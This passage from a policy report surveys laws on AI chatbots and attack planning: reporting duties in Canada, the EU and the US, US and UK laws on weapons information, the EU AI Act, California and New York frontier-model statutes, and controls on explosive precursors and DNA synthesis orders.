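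### What governments have proposed and enacted

Canada reacted fastest. *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ministers questioned OpenAI's safety team on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the shooting, and warned that they would legislate if the company did not quickly improve its procedures. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, then asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police. The results of such a review would be worth publishing, because they could show how many flagged accounts resembled the shooter's and how many of those users had harmed nobody.

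Canadian experts disagreed about the right law. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to include chatbots in planned legislation on online harms, and the government reconvened an expert panel on the subject. Geist (2026), a law professor, thought it would be a mistake to lower the standard for reporting to the police or to extend reporting duties to every service that handles users' content. If the present standards are too strict, he wants the government to write uniform requirements. He also wants companies to publish yearly totals of what they disclose. Under uniform rules, a user's chance of being reported would at least not depend on which chatbot he chose. Yearly totals would be more useful if they also included how many reports the police found groundless.

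In the United States, chatbot companies have no clear legal obligation to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki. Federal law allows communications providers to disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger. The courts may create a duty before Congress does, since British Columbia is seeking damages and an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

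The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, which covers a post on a social network more clearly than a private conversation with a chatbot. The Act also does not require companies to monitor everything their users write, so a company that reviews fewer conversations has fewer threats to report, a weakness of any duty that applies only to what a company already knows.

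## What does the law forbid and require?

A duty to report threats can help only after someone has revealed their intentions. Other laws apply earlier, to weapons instructions, to the companies that develop AI models, or to the materials an attacker needs. The criminal law on instructions is the oldest of these, and legislators wrote it with human authors and readers in mind. The laws on AI developers are recent and mostly concern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so they barely cover the conventional attacks that make up nearly all terrorism.

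### Teaching people to make weapons: the American rule

Congress passed section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code in 1999, after the Department of Justice had reported on bombmaking manuals. The section covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. These acts are crimes if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Congressional Research Service notes that "any person" includes companies, which can be fined up to $500,000.

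A chemistry teacher whose pupil later builds a bomb has therefore committed no crime under this law, unless she wanted the bombing or knew that the pupil planned it. In 2020, a US soldier who had sent bomb-making information to an undercover FBI agent pleaded guilty under section 842(p) and received two and a half years in prison.

Congress included these conditions because of the First Amendment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish people for advocating violence unless they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Posting instructions online for strangers to read at any time would rarely meet that test. But lower courts have treated teaching differently when it is part of a specific crime. The Congressional Research Service lists convictions of people who showed clients how to file fraudulent tax returns, and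 of a defendant who taught a group to build bombs for a civil disorder they expected.

A civil case about a manual for contract killers tested how far this reasoning applies to a publisher who never meets the reader. In 1993, a man who owned the manual murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse for money. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for helping him. Paladin accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders and that the book had helped this killer. It argued only that the First Amendment protected it anyway, and the trial judge agreed.

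Judge Luttig wrote the appeal court's decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), which reversed that ruling and sent the case to trial. He reasoned that a person who helps with a crime on purpose gets no special protection just because the help consists of words or many people can buy it. But he added that the First Amendment may protect a publisher who merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse the information. Otherwise, people who publish to "large, undifferentiated audiences" might stop publishing useful and entirely innocent material for fear of being sued.

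Paladin had conceded its intentions, so the ruling left open what relatives would have to prove against a publisher that denied having such intentions. A later case partly answered that question. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, victims of an attempted contract murder sued Paladin in Oregon in 2001. The court let the suit proceed without any concessions from Paladin because it thought the book's content and marketing made the publisher's intention clear. Paladin's insurer settled both cases before a jury could decide. Paladin, which had sold about 13,000 copies, agreed to stop selling the book, but used copies are still widely available online.

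### Possessing information: the British rule

Under section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000*, a person commits an offence by collecting, recording or possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone intended an attack. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years.

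Read literally, these words would cover a train timetable. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025) describes a narrower offence, limited to information that by its very nature is designed to give a terrorist practical help. Hall, a senior barrister, was Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2019 until November 2026. On his description, the offence would cover an attack manual but not a concert hall's opening hours, even if an attacker had written them down.

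A defendant can escape conviction by showing a reasonable excuse. The Act now lists journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, and also protects people who had no reason to believe that a document contained such information. Parliament added these examples in 2019, eleven years after the police arrested the Nottingham student over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded for his research. They would make his position clearer today, although a suspect may still be arrested before he can explain his excuse. Novelists and curious teenagers aren't listed, so they have to rely on the general defence of reasonable excuse.

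Someone in Ohio who downloads a bomb manual out of curiosity has not broken section 842(p), because he has not taught anyone, but someone in London who does the same may have committed a serious crime. The British rule lets the police act before a plot has formed, which is valuable when the suspect is a lone attacker who confides in nobody. It also exposes people who were never going to hurt anyone to prosecution.

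### When a model writes the text

A chatbot is not a person in law, so it can't commit either offence. Hall makes this point about Britain and adds that a human cannot conspire with a chatbot or encourage one to commit a crime. Prosecutors therefore have to look at the people who make or use the chatbot.

British law is simpler to apply to the user. If a chatbot gives him practical instructions for an attack and he keeps them, section 58 applies as it would to a downloaded manual. If he also intends an attack, he commits the more serious offence of preparing for terrorism. Hall found a small gap in the offence of receiving terrorist training, which does not cover someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to train himself, because no other person is training him. The gap probably matters little, since other offences cover most of what he is doing. In the United States, a user who only asks questions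 is not teaching anybody, so prosecutors would have to charge him with something else, such as attempting the attack.

These laws are harder to apply to developers. An American prosecutor would have to show that the company intended a violent crime or knew that this particular user did. A large AI company knows that some of its users are dangerous, just as a hardware shop knows that some of its customers are, but that is different from knowing what a particular user intends. If a user tells a chatbot he is planning a bombing and it helps him, his message makes his intention clear, but perhaps no employee read it. The case against the company would be stronger if a reviewer had read the threat and the company had let the user go on getting instructions. Whether the company would be liable in these cases is largely untested, and a rule based on what employees know would again give companies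 a reason to monitor users less closely.

Luttig's qualification about large audiences fits a chatbot only in part. A company offers one model to hundreds of millions of people, as a publisher offers one book, and markets it for lawful purposes. But each answer goes to a single user and responds to what that user has said. A user who has said he wants to kill someone is hard to describe as part of an undifferentiated audience. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Courts may address these questions further in the lawsuits against OpenAI over the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University.

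Hall thinks British terrorism law should not apply to a developer who merely fails to build good enough safeguards into a general-purpose model. He considers that conduct too remote from any attack, and compares the developer with manufacturers of other dual-use items, such as knives. Someone who creates a model intending it to help terrorists already commits several offences. A person may also break section 58 by possessing a model specially adapted to give attack instructions, even if he plans no attack, because the model can count as information useful to terrorists.

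Under this reading, a person who downloads an ordinary open-weight model possesses something that can answer dangerous questions but that nobody designed for that purpose. Someone who retrains it on terrorist manuals has probably broken the law. A model with its safeguards removed falls between these cases. Hall thinks that removing them is too remote from terrorism unless the person does it specifically to make the model produce terrorist content. The same altered model could therefore be legal for a safety researcher to possess but illegal for an extremist.

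Hall also considered a new offence of making or supplying a terrorist chatbot, based on the British law against hacking tools. He thought it would be immensely difficult to prove that someone had designed a chatbot for so narrow a purpose, and preferred an offence aimed at programs designed to stir up hatred. He thought existing law was adequate for help with planning attacks where the person intended terrorism. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025), the home secretary, broadly agreed but recognised "some practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to AI developers. Her department was considering legislation.

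Parliament has since created an offence of the kind Hall discussed, but for a different harm. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises making or supplying AI tools for generating images of child sexual abuse. Such images have no legitimate use, so the offence is easier to define. The Act also allows ministers to extend duties in the Online Safety Act to chatbots, many of which had fallen outside it because users talk only to the chatbot. Ministers could use this power to make companies deal with terrorist material that their models generate. Osborne Clarke wrote in June that the Act "only lays the groundwork", and the power creates no duty by itself.

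### The EU's AI Act

Laws written for AI developers don't depend on proving intention, because they regulate how a company manages risk. The European Union's AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. These rules apply even if the model's weights are free to download.

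The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the European Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Omnibus, an amending law passed shortly before, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

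The Act gives little detail on how to assess a risk. A code of practice supplies more, and the independent experts who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to show that they do.

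CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include bombings with conventional explosives or attacks on venues.

They are not clearly excluded either. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that these include risks to public safety and public security. A developer could reasonably conclude that help with planning a bombing is one of them. It could also make a fairly strong case for the opposite, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can organise ordinary facts into a plan. That argument is less convincing for explosives, where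 a stronger model might correct mistakes that a weaker one would make. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how it will treat such arguments or whether the Act has made any model safer.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

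The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. A bombing planned with a chatbot's advice fits neither description, regardless of the death toll, because the weapon is conventional and a person carries out the attack.

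SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This nearly writes the public-availability argument into law. A court would have to decide whether scattered papers are "substantially similar" to an explanation that combines them. Judge Warren faced a very similar question in the *Progressive* case.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and has the same computing and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

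| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Models with the strictest duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much as in California |
| Weapons risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, under the code | The same four, if a model gives expert-level help | Much as in California |
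| Conventional attack planning | Arguably included | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither state tells a company how safe its model has to be. A developer can set a weak standard, publish it and comply. The laws still improve on the voluntary promises that came before, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own published framework, and anyone can compare what the companies have promised. Using training computation to decide which models the laws cover is cruder. It is easy to check, but a developer that learns to train equally capable models with less computation moves them out of the laws' reach without making them less dangerous.

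### What the federal government asks for

Most of what the US government asks of AI developers is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, test their major new models before and after release. The agreements give the government no power to stop a release. The Trump administration kept the arrangement and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

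The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors could ease the problem of companies evaluating themselves if the companies give them enough access and can't replace a critical one, but a voluntary accord guarantees neither condition.

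Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. The only one written specifically about terrorism is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which the House of Representatives passed by voice vote in November 2025, as Swindle reports in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*. It would require the secretary of homeland security to assess each year how terrorist organisations use generative AI, but would place no duty on AI companies. These assessments could supply some of the systematic evidence that counts of cases lack, especially if they included plotters who didn't use AI. But a bill about terrorist organisations may miss the lone teenagers who appear in many of the known cases. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

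Three other proposals would regulate the most capable models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
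- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This seems to cover an AI agent that damages somebody's property by itself. It is less clear that it would cover a chatbot that answered a user's questions before an attack, since the user carried out the attack. A power to block new models would do more against biological weapons than against attacks on venues, which existing models can already help plan.

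GAO's tests may lead Congress to pay more attention to conventional attacks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that Senator Hassan, who requested the tests, plans at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027. GAO provided evidence of a problem but made no recommendations for solving it. Senators could usefully ask the companies what share of such requests their current models refuse, and ask GAO what the same investigators could have done with a search engine.

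### Controls on explosive materials

Laws on AI developers can do little once a person has good instructions, whether from a model on his own computer or an old manual. He still needs materials, so controls on materials remain useful however good models become.

The European Union has the more complete system for explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, in force since February 2021, covers precursors, the ordinary chemicals people can use to make explosives. Members of the public may not buy the most dangerous ones above set concentrations unless their country issues licences and they hold one. Sellers must check that business customers have a plausible professional need, and must report suspicious transactions, thefts and large disappearances within 24 hours. The rules also cover online marketplaces. Britain has its own licensing system, and Hall notes that Britain placed new obligations on sellers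 in 2023, after the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017.

American controls are patchier. Federal law requires a licence or permit to acquire commercial explosives, but no comparable national system covers ordinary sales of precursors. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies found gaps, particularly in shops and online, and recommended stronger controls. A federal programme that required high-risk chemical facilities to protect their stocks lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it, and had not been restored two years later. Many of the other measures are voluntary schemes that teach shop staff which purchases to report.

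Such reports can stop an attack. In 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and a freight company reported the same shipment. The FBI found that the student had been researching targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The tip came from people who noticed something odd while doing their ordinary jobs, and a chatbot could not have supplied the chemical he had ordered.

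We can't tell from one case how often controls work. The European Commission found in 2018 that an earlier version of its regulation had made dangerous precursors less available and led to more reports. But nobody can count the people who gave up because they couldn't buy what they wanted, and the number of bombings also depends on policing and on how many people want to attack. Some bombers will switch to another material, a knife or a vehicle, but the control still helps if the switch makes the attack less deadly.

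Controls on chemicals do not help against attacks that require none. For these attacks, Britain has put duties on venues. Its Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law after a victim of the Manchester bombing, will require many places where at least 200 people may gather to have procedures for an attack, such as evacuation or locking the doors. Larger venues will have to do more. The advantage of these duties is that they don't depend on knowing how an attacker made his plan. They will not begin before April 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

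### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the equivalent control point is the company that makes DNA to order. Scientists buy DNA from these companies, and someone trying to create a dangerous virus might do the same. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A vaccine laboratory can pass the customer check even if its order matches a dangerous organism, so screening is a form of managed access.

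Most screening of gene synthesis orders has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common protocol and say they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of attackers' orders that get screened is probably well below 80%, because attackers can choose companies that don't screen. Companies that screen also bear costs that those competitors avoid.

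Governments have moved slowly towards making the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. In 2024, the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which would have left privately funded buyers free to order from anyone. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory, and early in 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would do the same in the United States.

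The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments, although screening was supposed to catch such orders. The software has improved since then, partly through patches that Wittmann and colleagues developed with four screening companies. A rule that made screening mandatory would need regular tests like the one in 2023, because a company could otherwise buy the software, ignore its warnings and still claim to screen.

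Screening DNA orders would also leave some routes open. Laboratories can now buy machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house, so a rule has to cover the machines as well as the orders. A law in one country doesn't bind suppliers in another. Some dangerous organisms occur in nature, so a person might try to obtain one without ordering any DNA. In the United States, a separate programme legally requires laboratories to register before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and requires the people who handle them to pass a security check.
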